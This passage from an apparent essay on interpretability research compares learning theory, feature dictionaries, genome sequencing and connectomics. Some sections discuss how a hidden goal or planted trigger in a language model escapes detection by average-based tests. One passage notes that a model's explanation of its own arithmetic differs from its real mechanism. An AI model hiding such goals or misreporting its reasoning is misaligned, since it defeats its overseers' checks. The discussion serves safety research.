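
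Minimizing a loss of u² + v² fixes both weights, u and v. The settings with loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. Minimizing (u + v)² fixes only the sum of the weights, so the settings with loss below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, which gives λ = ½. In general, a lower λ means a simpler solution.

Now imagine choosing the weights at random, with a strong preference for settings that fit n training examples. A region whose best average loss is L gets a weight of e⁻ⁿᴸ for its fit. Only settings within about 1/n of that loss count for much, and their volume is roughly n to the power −λ. Multiplying the two and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy

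F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

Learning favors the region with the lowest F. The formula resembles the one for free energy in thermodynamics, where a material's state depends on a trade-off between energy and entropy. Both allow sudden changes. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A but a λ higher by 10. With few examples, A has the lower F because it is simpler. B has the lower F once 0.001n exceeds 10 log n, at about 117,000 examples. Near that point, a small increase in data greatly changes what the model has learned.

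Real training does not choose weights at random in this way. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) say that the match between ordinary training and this idealised version is a hypothesis. Researchers also often apply the formula to stages of a single training run, where n is not simply the number of steps. Some apparent phase changes may have a more ordinary explanation. Barez and colleagues point out that smooth changes in a network's components can produce a sharp jump in a coarse score. For example, if a task needs ten correct steps in a row, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% lifts the score from 11% to 60%.

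The experiments so far are encouraging on a small scale. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is valid. A network can check that the brackets are properly nested, or only that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones. Both methods were perfect on the training data, but only the second accepts a string such as "))((". Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the λ of each method and used the estimates to choose which examples to emphasise. Retraining on the altered data changed the proportion of networks that learned each method. They also used reweighted data to speed up or delay the formation of a circuit that continues repeated patterns in a language model with 3 million parameters.

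Safety researchers have good reason to care about the bracket result, because two networks with the same loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and the experimenters influenced which kind of network they got. But they knew both methods in advance, and nobody has that knowledge for a frontier model.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran a harder test on Pythia-1B, an open language model. They first used interventions to identify the parts that match brackets. Then, at 154 points in training, they measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in the weights of each of its 144 main components, including the attention heads. Changes in this sensitivity tracked changes in how much bracket matching depended on the component, with a median correlation of 0.51.

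Much of that correlation was a trend shared across the whole model, so sensitivity is a fairly good sign that something is changing but doesn't reliably show where. Counting the constrained directions in a component was more specific, but the count did not track the component's growth after its role in the circuit had formed. Ji and colleagues also found that the standard way of estimating λ at this scale moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions, so earlier estimates may describe a different network from the trained one.

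### Testing a description by intervening

The bracket matchers show that agreement on the training data is weak evidence for an account of what a network computes. Causal abstraction is a formal test that asks more of such an account. Researchers write down a simple high-level model with its own variables, together with a translation τ that specifies which activations carry each variable. They choose interventions on the network and, for each one, the matching intervention on the high-level model. The description passes if, for every pair,

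τ(network after the intervention) = high-level model after the matching intervention

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and researchers think it first adds a and b, stores the sum, and then adds c. They run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. Then they copy the activations thought to store a + b from the second run, where they should represent 9, into the first run. If the description is right, the network now answers 9 + 3 = 12. If it still answers 6, the network does not use those activations as the sum, even though a probe may read the sum from them perfectly.

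A gas passes this kind of test because one extra joule of heat raises its temperature by the same amount, whichever molecules receive the energy first. Engineers can therefore treat temperature as a cause in their calculations and ignore the molecules.

The test can be too easy, though. If the translation is complicated enough, it can do the computation itself, and a description will pass whether or not the network works that way. Researchers therefore usually restrict the translation, for instance to directions in the activations. Even then, passing shows only that the description holds for the interventions and inputs they tried. If the description predicts 95% of the results, the other 5% may include the cases that matter most for safety.

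### Averages and rare failures

The steam boiler is a better analogy for safety than the steam inside it, because whether the boiler bursts depends on its weakest plate or rivet, whereas the pressure is an average over molecules. A reader's comment under *Quick Paper Review* similarly distinguishes gas behavior, which almost any large collection of molecules can show, from fatigue and fracture, which can depend on the particular sample.

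Adding parts has opposite effects on the average and the weakest part. If each of N rivets independently has a probability p of a dangerous flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each rivet has a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, a set of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one dangerous rivet. As the number of rivets grows, this chance rises, even though their average strength becomes more predictable.

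Something similar applies to a hidden goal in a language model. Suppose it changes the model's behaviour on one prompt in a million. Even if the loss on those prompts rose by 10, a huge increase, the average loss would rise by only 0.00001, so a scaling law would not help find the goal. A safety test with 10,000 random prompts would include a trigger about 1% of the time, while a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would receive about 100 triggers daily.

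Simon and colleagues explicitly prioritise accurate predictions of average behaviour over guarantees about the worst case. That aim is reasonable for a theory of training, but achieving it would leave most of this problem unaddressed.

Physicists can predict some rare events from large-scale quantities. For example, the rate at which molecules cross an energy barrier depends in a simple way on the barrier's height and the temperature. This rule works because all the molecules face the same barrier. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested a similar rule on toy networks, including ones that suddenly generalise long after memorising their training data. Some of the paper's results matched known laws and others deviated from the theory. Even a reliable rule for when such changes happen would not show whether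 a particular model has a hidden goal.

### Useful levels in between

A planner can choose a level of description between averages and a full list of weights. In 1921 the engineer Alan Griffith explained why glass breaks under much less stress than the bonds between its atoms should withstand. Glass contains small cracks, and the stress that breaks it is inversely proportional to the square root of the crack's length, so a crack four times as long halves the strength. Predicting when a piece of glass will break therefore takes more detail than its average strength, but much less than a description of every atom. Engineers can inspect a structure for cracks above a certain length and ignore nearly everything else about the material.

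This is probably the best reply to the worry about averages, and it is a more hopeful precedent for interpretability than the gas laws. Features and circuits are candidates for such a level. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) proposes another, based on how a model's components respond to small changes in the training data. The method groups pieces of text that produce similar responses. In Pythia models, it found linked groups for structures such as web-page markup and blocks of code.

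Griffith had an advantage over interpretability researchers because a crack is an obvious thing to look for. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that the parts engineers build into a network are poor units of explanation. Individual neurons and attention heads respond to unrelated things, single layers are too coarse, and some representations may stretch across several layers. Researchers therefore have to discover the right units as well as measure them. They also do not know whether a hidden goal would appear as one distinct thing, like a crack, or as slight changes throughout the network.

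Researchers can at least find out when a level of description is wrong. A description is too coarse for a given purpose if two networks match on every quantity it contains and still differ in the behaviour that matters. Training loss is too coarse for the bracket task. A description is too fine if researchers can change its details substantially without changing the behaviour. Individual weights are often too fine, because coordinated changes to several weights can cancel out.

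A team that wants to monitor training with a single number such as λ could test it before relying on it, by training 20 ordinary models from different random starting weights and 20 more with a planted rare behaviour. If the number varies as much among the ordinary models as between the two groups, it is the wrong level of description for detecting that behaviour. If it flags all 20 planted cases and none of the ordinary ones, the result is promising but modest, because a method that misses 14% of such cases would still flag all 20 about one time in 20.

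## Deciding whether to list every part: the Human Genome Project

Features and circuits may be a useful level of description, but nobody has a complete list of either for any large model. A funder could pay for such a list first and let other researchers work out how to use it. Biologists made this choice around 1990, when they set out to read all of human DNA. Interpretability researchers are partway through a similar effort and have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract tens of millions of features from language models.

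### A plan that many biologists opposed

DNA stores information in the order of four chemical units called bases, abbreviated A, C, G and T. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, and sequencing it means finding their order. Genes are particular stretches of the sequence, and most of the well-known ones contain the instructions for a protein.

The US Congress first funded the project in fiscal year 1988. In 1990, NIH and the Department of Energy published a joint plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), which asked for about $200 million a year for some 15 years. By then, scientists had sequenced roughly 5 million human bases, in scattered pieces. One person with the best machine could sequence about 2,000 bases a day, so the whole genome would have taken that person 1.5 million days. Sequencing cost $2–5 per base, so the whole genome would have cost $6–15 billion, while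 the project's total budget was $3 billion.

David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, estimated in the mid-1980s that sequencing the human genome would take 100 years. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this about right for the technology of 1985. In 1990, 55 scientists from 33 institutions wrote to NIH to protest the project. According to Utz's *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, all of them objected to the cost. One predicted that the work would be too dull to attract good researchers, and another pointed out that about 95% of the genome does not code for proteins and looked like junk. The chemist Christian Anfinsen preferred to start with the regions involved in known diseases, much as pragmatic interpretability researchers now prefer to start with known safety problems.

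The planners had already accepted part of this criticism. In February 1988 the National Research Council recommended mapping the genome first and sequencing it when the technology improved, a recommendation that Time credited with turning opinion in the project's favour. The 1990 plan ruled out sequencing even one whole human chromosome until the cost fell below 50 cents a base. Until then, researchers would build maps, improve the machines and practise on smaller genomes such as yeast's.

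### Why the project could finish

The consortium announced a draft in June 2000 and declared the project complete in April 2003, more than two years early. The project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, including the maps and the work on other organisms.

The project had a defined end point, which was to finish 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) reports that the finished sequence covered about 99% of that part. Although the project was called complete, about 8% of the whole genome was still unread, because machines read DNA in short pieces that computers join where they overlap, and a piece from a long repetitive stretch fits in many places. Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, filled the gaps for every chromosome except Y by combining very long but error-prone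 readings with shorter, more accurate ones. The missing regions contained 99 predicted protein-coding genes, confirming the expectation in the 2003 announcement that there would be very few.

The four possible bases were also known. Each position in the DNA holds one of them, no matter who reads it, so a second laboratory could sequence the same DNA and count the disagreements. That made it possible to set a standard of fewer than one error in 10,000 bases. Finally, the cost fell to less than 9 cents a base by late 2002, or about $270 million for 3 billion bases. ITIF (2018) gives a similar figure of $300 million for a human genome in 2000, and $1,500 for one in 2016.

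Biologists did much worse at predicting the number of genes. In the 1990 plan they expected 50,000 to 100,000, but the 2022 sequence has 19,969 predicted protein-coding genes. Biologists can identify a base by its chemistry, but to identify a gene they have to work out what a stretch of DNA does.

### Quick results and slow ones

The project's first product was shared data. Under the Bermuda Principles of 1996, laboratories released new DNA sequence every day. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan trace these principles to the data-sharing habits of researchers who studied the worm *C. elegans*. Celera, a private competitor, sequenced some genes first and restricted their use for up to two years. The economist Heidi Williams found that those genes attracted 20–30% less subsequent research and product development than comparable genes in the public domain.

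Research on single-gene disorders also benefited quickly. Researchers knew of fewer than 100 human disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 by 2003. Like the traits Mendel studied in peas, each of these disorders has one main cause, so a family study can narrow the search to one region, and the sequence shows which genes are in that region.

The 1990 plan had also promised help with common diseases, in which many genes play a part. To find these genes, researchers turned to genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which compare large numbers of people at up to millions of positions in the genome and look for variants that are more frequent in those with a disease. The effects were small. According to *Human Complex Trait Genetics*, the median odds ratio around 2012 was 1.1, so a typical variant raised the odds of a disease by a tenth. By then, researchers had linked about 180 places in the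 genome to height, which together explained around 12% of the genetic variation in height.

Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, cite a later study of 5.4 million people that found 12,111 variants, which explain about 40% of the variation in height, or half of the roughly 80% that is inherited. A list 67 times as long thus explains about four times as much. The variants found for some diseases have explained less. *Re-evaluating the relationship between missing heritability and the microbiome* puts the heritability of schizophrenia at 81%, of which the significant variants in one large study explained about 3 percentage points.

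Even a reliable entry on such a list needs further explanation. Hawkes and colleagues write that researchers still do not know which variant or gene is responsible at most of these locations. In 2007, researchers found that variants inside a gene called FTO were linked to obesity, so many of them studied FTO. Experiments in 2014 and 2015 suggested that the variants act largely on two other genes, one of them about half a million bases away.

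With that extra work, the lists can be very useful. GWAS led researchers to BCL11A, a gene that switches off the fetal form of haemoglobin after birth. They established how the switch works, and in 2023 regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that disables the switch in blood cells. Drug programmes with genetic support also succeed more often, as the earlier comparison of drug targets showed. But the treatment came 20 years after the finished sequence, and each success needed its own experiments.

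Estimates of the economic return make the project look far better than this. In 2011 the Battelle Memorial Institute credited it with $796 billion of economic output, or $141 for every federal dollar after inflation. That is more than ten times the return that even Jones and Summers's generous formula gives for research in general. Battelle added up the activity of the whole genomics industry, including wages and purchases, which are costs to whoever pays them. It also did not subtract the output that would have occurred without the project, although Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, had told the Senate that individual researchers would sequence the genome anyway. A foundation linked to a manufacturer of sequencing machines paid for the study. For these reasons, a planner should give the $141 figure very little weight.

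### ENCODE and the meaning of "functional"

In 2003 the US genome institute started ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, to find out which parts of the sequence do something. The researchers looked for biochemical activity, such as a protein attaching to the DNA or the cell copying it into RNA. In 2012 they announced that 80% of the genome had a biochemical function.

Dan Graur and other evolutionary biologists objected that activity is weak evidence of function. If a stretch of DNA matters, harmful mutations in it tend to die out, so it changes slowly. Only around 10% of the genome shows this pattern. Onions also have about five times as much DNA as people and presumably do not need it all. In 2014 members of the ENCODE consortium accepted that biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence lead to different conclusions and that none is enough alone. The catalogue is still widely used,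 because researchers can look up what is active near a suspicious variant.

The geneticist Sean Eddy proposed putting random DNA into a cell as a control, to see how much of it looks functional. In a close equivalent for interpretability, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained on GPT-2 with SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. Automatic labelling can still give the second set plausible explanations that score well. A convincing label therefore shows that a pattern exists but not that the network uses it, much as a biochemical signal doesn't show that a piece of DNA is functional.

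### How complete the feature dictionaries are

In May 2024, Anthropic built one of the largest dictionaries, with 34 million features from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the features never activated in a large sample of text, leaving roughly 12 million that did. The dictionary left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Anthropic also found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name all of them.

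A month later OpenAI described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When its researchers replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth as much computing power.

Open collections spread their features over many layers. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, has more than 30 million features across over 400 SAEs, though many probably overlap. Llama Scope has about 21 million features across 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. In December 2025, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Its tools contain more than a trillion parameters in total. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues name the two Gemma collections as the main open resources for models above 10 billion parameters.

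### Whether two runs produce the same list

The features in a dictionary depend on its size. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for the word "bank" splits into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger dictionary. Sometimes a specific feature also takes over part of a general one. A feature for words starting with S may then fail to respond to "short", because "short" has its own feature. A monitor built on the general feature would miss such cases without any warning.

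A larger dictionary does not necessarily get closer to basic units, either. In 2025 Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the features of the first. It split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Any or none of these could be basic units.

The random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, matters even more. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary. This makes it harder to find a hidden goal, which would probably be rare.

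This could simply mean that each run samples a different part of a long but fixed list. If a layer has N features and each run finds n of them at random, two runs share a fraction n/N of their entries, and k runs together find

N × (1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ)

If each run finds n = 131,000 features and n/N = 0.3, the total number of features, N, is about 437,000. Ten runs would find 97% of them, and only 4% of the tenth run's entries would be new. Rare features would make the combined list level off more slowly, but if most of the tenth run's features were still new, that would be strong evidence against a fixed list. This experiment is affordable on a small model, and a funder should want the result before paying to catalogue a large one.

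Some methods make the runs agree more. *Aligned Training* (2026) changes how the SAE learns, and measures agreement by finding the most similar direction in one dictionary for each feature in the other, then averaging the similarities. But a high score can be misleading. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines an earlier method that seemed to give very stable dictionaries and attributes the result to the starting point and the choice of metric. If two runs start with nearly the same dictionary, they can end with similar ones even when the data didn't make them converge, so the test has to start from different dictionaries and track whether they become more similar.

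### Applying the project's conditions to features

A neural network's weights are its closest equivalent to a genome's DNA sequence, and developers can read them once training ends. In that sense, interpretability research starts with the equivalent of the Human Genome Project already complete. A feature dictionary is more like ENCODE, because each entry involves a judgement about which patterns count as parts. A funder who hears features described as a model's "genome" should therefore expect ENCODE's difficulties.

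Listing a network's features also has no clear end point. The genome planners could stop at the gene-containing regions, but nothing similar marks off the important part of a network's activations. Researchers can measure reconstruction error precisely, but they have no comparable error rate for the claim that a feature is real and its label is right. Repeating the run gives 30% agreement for features, compared with 99.99% for DNA, where repetition settled such questions.

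Cost is the most favourable condition, because developers can automate both the training and the labelling. But the human genome barely changes from one century to the next, whereas companies replace their models within months. DeepMind built one collection for Gemma 2 and had to build another for Gemma 3. Cataloguing models is therefore closer to a recurring expense than to a single payment like the $2.7 billion for the Human Genome Project.

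Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as "a pragmatically useful decomposition" and giving up on a universal list. This is a good reply to much of the criticism. Geneticists worked for 20 years with a reference sequence that had errors and large gaps. Even the 2000 draft, with about 150,000 gaps, helped people find genes. A shared dictionary of features saves each laboratory from training its own and lets one team check another's claim about the same feature. Anthropic's auditors got useful leads from SAE features without a complete set.

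Sharing one dictionary carries a risk that sharing one reference genome did not. Two people differ at roughly one base in 1,000, so one reference serves almost everyone. Two dictionaries for the same layer can differ in most of their entries, so teams that all use the same one may agree on findings that reflect accidental features of its training run. A claim that matters for safety should therefore also hold in a second dictionary trained with a different seed. For routine use, a stability score beside each entry would help, and it may not require many training runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim and Dasari (2026) predict a feature's stability from six easily computed statistics of a single run. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tend to be more stable.

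The 50-cent rule is the part of the genome plan most worth copying. A funder could support modest open dictionaries for a few widely studied models now, and withhold money for an exhaustive catalogue until independent runs agree on, say, 90% of the entries, including the rare ones. Until then, the larger budget should go to research on what the units are.

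## Deciding whether to trace every connection: connectomes and simulated brains

Even a stable list of features would not show how the features affect one another. Neuroscientists have a similar problem explaining how brain cells produce behaviour. Some have tried to solve it by mapping every connection in a nervous system, others by simulating a brain on a computer. A model file already gives interpretability researchers both a complete map of the connections and a network they can run. Neuroscience therefore offers some evidence about how useful a complete map is.

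### How researchers map a nervous system

A connectome is a list of all the neurons in a nervous system and all the synapses, the contact points where one neuron passes signals to another. To make one, researchers preserve the tissue, photograph it in extremely thin layers with an electron microscope, and follow each neuron from one image to the next.

Sydney Brenner's group in Cambridge began with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long. The biologist Gerald Rubin, then a student there, recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that in 1971 the laboratory already had a large computer for tracing the neurons automatically. After about two years the group realised the computer was far too weak, and traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens on photographic prints. John White and colleagues published the map in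 1986.

| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | 302 | About 5,000 |
| Brain of a female fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 | About 50 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | 2025 | About 84,000 | About 500 million |
| Brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly | 2025 preprint, published 2026 | 166,691 | 312 million receiving sites |

The teams counted synapses in different ways, so the last column is only a rough guide. The mouse map includes recordings of tens of thousands of its neurons, made while the animal watched films, but researchers had corrected only a small part of the automatic tracing by hand. In June 2026 another team published a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 160,000 neurons. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, the map suggests that local circuits near the legs and wings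 control many behaviours without a single command centre in the brain. The male map followed in September, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date.

When Rubin's fly project began, he estimated that tracing the brain by hand would take 250 people two decades, or 5,000 person-years, according to HHMI, the institute that employed him. Software now does most of the tracing and people correct its mistakes. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) report that seven microscopes took 13 months to image the male fly, and that the corrections took about 44 person-years. That is roughly half an hour per neuron. At the same rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take more than 20 million person-years.

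A "complete" connectome still contains errors and unchecked neurons. The software that detects synapses misses about 19% of them, and about 18% of those it reports are false. Only 40.1% of the connections in the male map have both ends in neurons that somebody has checked. Strong connections consist of many synapses, so researchers can usually still find them.

### What researchers could predict from the wiring

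The worm map helped explain simple reflexes almost at once. To find out how a worm backs away from a touch on the head, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring to pick out the few neurons that could carry the signal, killed them one at a time with a laser, and watched which worms stopped responding.

Progress on the whole nervous system was much slower. The map does not show how strong most synapses are or, in many cases, whether they excite or inhibit. Neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they do not touch, which can change how a circuit behaves, for example when a worm is hungry. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated worm neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals differed from what a model based on the anatomy predicted, partly because of these chemicals. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started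 in 2011, has built a simulated body and software for simulating the 302 neurons, but it has not reproduced the worm's full range of behaviour.

Two fly models published in 2024 did better. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The connectome fixed which neurons were connected and by how many synapses. The researchers did not know how quickly each type of neuron responds or how strong each type of synapse is, so they left 734 numbers open and set them by training the network to detect motion in video. The model's neurons behaved much like real ones measured in 26 earlier studies. So the wiring was enough once the researchers added a correct guess about what the circuit is for. They could make that guess because biologists had studied fly vision for decades.

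Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled nearly the whole fly brain, more than 125,000 neurons, without training the model. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the predicted chemical messenger. A single adjustable number scales all the connections. The model has no hormones, no background activity and no differences between cell types other than their wiring. When the researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. Roughly nine in ten of the predictions they tested were right.

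That accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. If most of the tested neurons have no effect on feeding, always predicting "no effect" will also score well. Feeding and grooming also depend on short routes from a sense organ to a muscle, where wiring should matter most. Shiu's model is nonetheless the best evidence that a map can save a lot of experimental work, because researchers can search the map for candidates and test only those in the laboratory. Berg and colleagues also used their map this way. They found one type of neuron that inhibits another with similar inputs and outputs, and suggest that the two have opposing effects on movement, though nobody has tested this yet.

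### The Human Brain Project

The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 and planned to spend about €1 billion on it over ten years. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led it, had said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within a decade. He wanted to combine data from many laboratories into ever larger simulations, starting with rodent brains, and use them to study brain diseases.

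At the time, the worm was the only animal with a complete connectome. In July 2014, after the project's leaders dropped a group of cognitive neuroscientists from its core plans, researchers published an open letter threatening a boycott, which more than 800 people eventually signed. The signatories objected to how the project was run and thought it was far too early to simulate the whole brain. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015. The project replaced its leadership structure and moved towards shared databases and computing tools.

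In 2015 Markram and colleagues published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. They had measured only a small fraction of the connections and filled in the rest using statistical rules. The simulation reproduced some activity patterns seen in real tissue, but critics asked what anyone had learned from it.

The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It did not produce a simulated human brain, but it did produce other useful results: a detailed atlas of the human brain, a research platform called EBRAINS, computers with brain-inspired chips, and personalised brain models that doctors were testing as an aid to epilepsy surgery.

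Markram's plan failed mainly because the project lacked the measurements that a simulation needs, a problem interpretability does not have. But even a perfect simulation would have left the critics' question open, because researchers would still have had to explain the simulation, just as interpretability researchers now have to explain language models.

### Neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers understand

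In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether more data would be enough. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and early Atari consoles, as if it were a brain. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or adds numbers held in small stores called registers. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and reconstructed the connections of all 3,510 transistors, which gave Jonas and Kording a connectome and an exact simulation.

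They ran the start of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each as a behaviour. They counted a transistor switching on as a neuron firing.

| Method | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group parts by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is one physical type |
| Disable one part at a time | 186 transistors that stopped exactly one game | They do simple jobs such as addition, which are not specific to any game |
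| Relate each part's activity to the screen | A few transistors that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown do not directly control brightness |
| Correlate parts | Weak links between pairs, strong patterns across 64 transistors | The same pattern appears in brains, although the chip's parts interact very simply |
| Average the activity in a region | Rhythms that look like brain waves | They are by-products of the computation |
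| Test whether one region's past helps forecast another's activity | A map of influences between regions | Some links are real, but others are false or missing |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they explain little of how the chip computes |

The experiment with disabled transistors is the easiest to misread. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference to any game, 1,560 stopped all three, and 186 stopped only one. Those 186 had different effects because the games use the chip's adders and registers in different ways while starting up. A researcher who didn't know this might wrongly announce the discovery of "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

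Neuroscientists disagreed about how much this proves. When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some in the audience said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary from moment to moment, have spare circuits that take over when others fail, and rewire themselves as they learn. Sejnowski argued that a brain, unlike a chip, has no software separate from its hardware. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic, and said it was unclear whether current methods would ever show how the brain computes.

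The differences Sejnowski points out are real, but several of them make brains harder to analyse than chips. If a spare circuit takes over, for instance, an experimenter may conclude that the damaged one did nothing. A better objection is that good experimenters choose tasks that isolate one kind of computation, while starting a video game uses nearly the whole chip at once. Jonas and Kording accept this and suggest that disabling transistors would have been much more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They also say they could have searched for adders had they known adders existed. Their study is therefore good evidence against collecting data without a hypothesis, but weaker evidence against neuroscience as its best practitioners do it.

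### Starting with a perfect map

Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that trained networks are a fairer test of neuroscience's tools than a microprocessor is. Trained networks learn their connections, spread their computations over many units and do some of the same tasks as animals. Sejnowski's point about software also applies to them, since their weights are the program.

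A neuroscientist whose explanation fails can blame an unrecorded brain region or an unmeasured chemical. Researchers who study artificial networks cannot, so their difficulties show that recording technology "was never the only bottleneck", as Lindsay puts it. She gives the example of a standard assumption in neuroscience, that a neuron that responds strongly to one kind of stimulus is important for processing it. Several teams found that such selectivity matters much less than expected in artificial networks, and that networks with more of it can even perform worse.

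Researchers don't have an answer key for a trained network as they do for the chip, but they can create one by building a network to carry out a program they wrote themselves, as a DeepMind team did in 2023 with a tool called Tracr. Lindsay reasonably worries that people who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it, and may design methods that find only the tidy mechanisms they expect. She would prefer researchers to use a method to form a hypothesis about an ordinary trained network, then run new experiments that could refute it. Both kinds of test cost little compared with a large research programme. A planner should ask for a test with a known answer first, because it also lets researchers count the false findings a method produces.

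Lindsay also quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". A convincing diagram should therefore count as only weak evidence of understanding by itself. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by what it allows people to do, such as predicting a network's behaviour on new inputs or controlling it more precisely.

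### Circuit tracing in language models

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, is the closest that interpretability has come to reading a large model's computation off a wiring diagram. The raw weights make a poor diagram because each neuron takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore draw a new one for each prompt:

1. Train a substitute for the model's neuron layers that uses a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.
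2. Run the prompt and add corrections so that the substitute gives exactly the original model's output.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones, and discard the weak links.
4. Group and label the remaining features by hand.
5. Change those features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the diagram implies.

Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than disabling a transistor provides, because the replacement shows both that the answer depends on the features and what they contribute to it.

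The method has also revealed mechanisms that people would not have guessed. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum and another computes the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead describes carrying the one.

These diagrams cover only part of the model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Without the corrections in step 2, the best substitute for a small test model chose the same next word as the original about half the time. The corrections make up the difference, but nobody knows what they represent. The original method also didn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, although Anthropic later extended it to explain some of this.

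Reading a diagram took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. If each attempt takes three hours and one in four succeeds, each successful explanation takes about 12 hours of work. A safety team can spend that long on a handful of alarming answers, but not on routine monitoring. The general problem remains in late 2026. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand of them may widen as models grow, and that models may reason in ways nobody can yet trace.

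### Training a model with fewer connections

In November 2025, Gao's group at OpenAI instead trained models with far fewer connections to explain. They forced most of the weights to zero during training, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a computation over many shared parts.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, such as choosing whether text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head then copies that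 information to the end of the text.

The group also used its explanation of one circuit to predict a failure. The circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging over the preceding text, so a long text should dilute the signal. When the researchers lengthened the text, the model began to make mistakes. Gao promises that ambitious interpretability will allow such predictions, although this model was very small.

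*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says that fully understanding many of these circuits takes about a day of human work. It also says that the test of whether a circuit is sufficient is slightly stricter than the one used for the 2022 Mary-and-John circuit. The researchers switch off everything outside the circuit by replacing each part's activation with its average over all kinds of training text. The 2022 team used averages over sentences like the one under study, which can leave useful information in place.

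The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability. The researchers also have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### Whether the explanations can grow with the models

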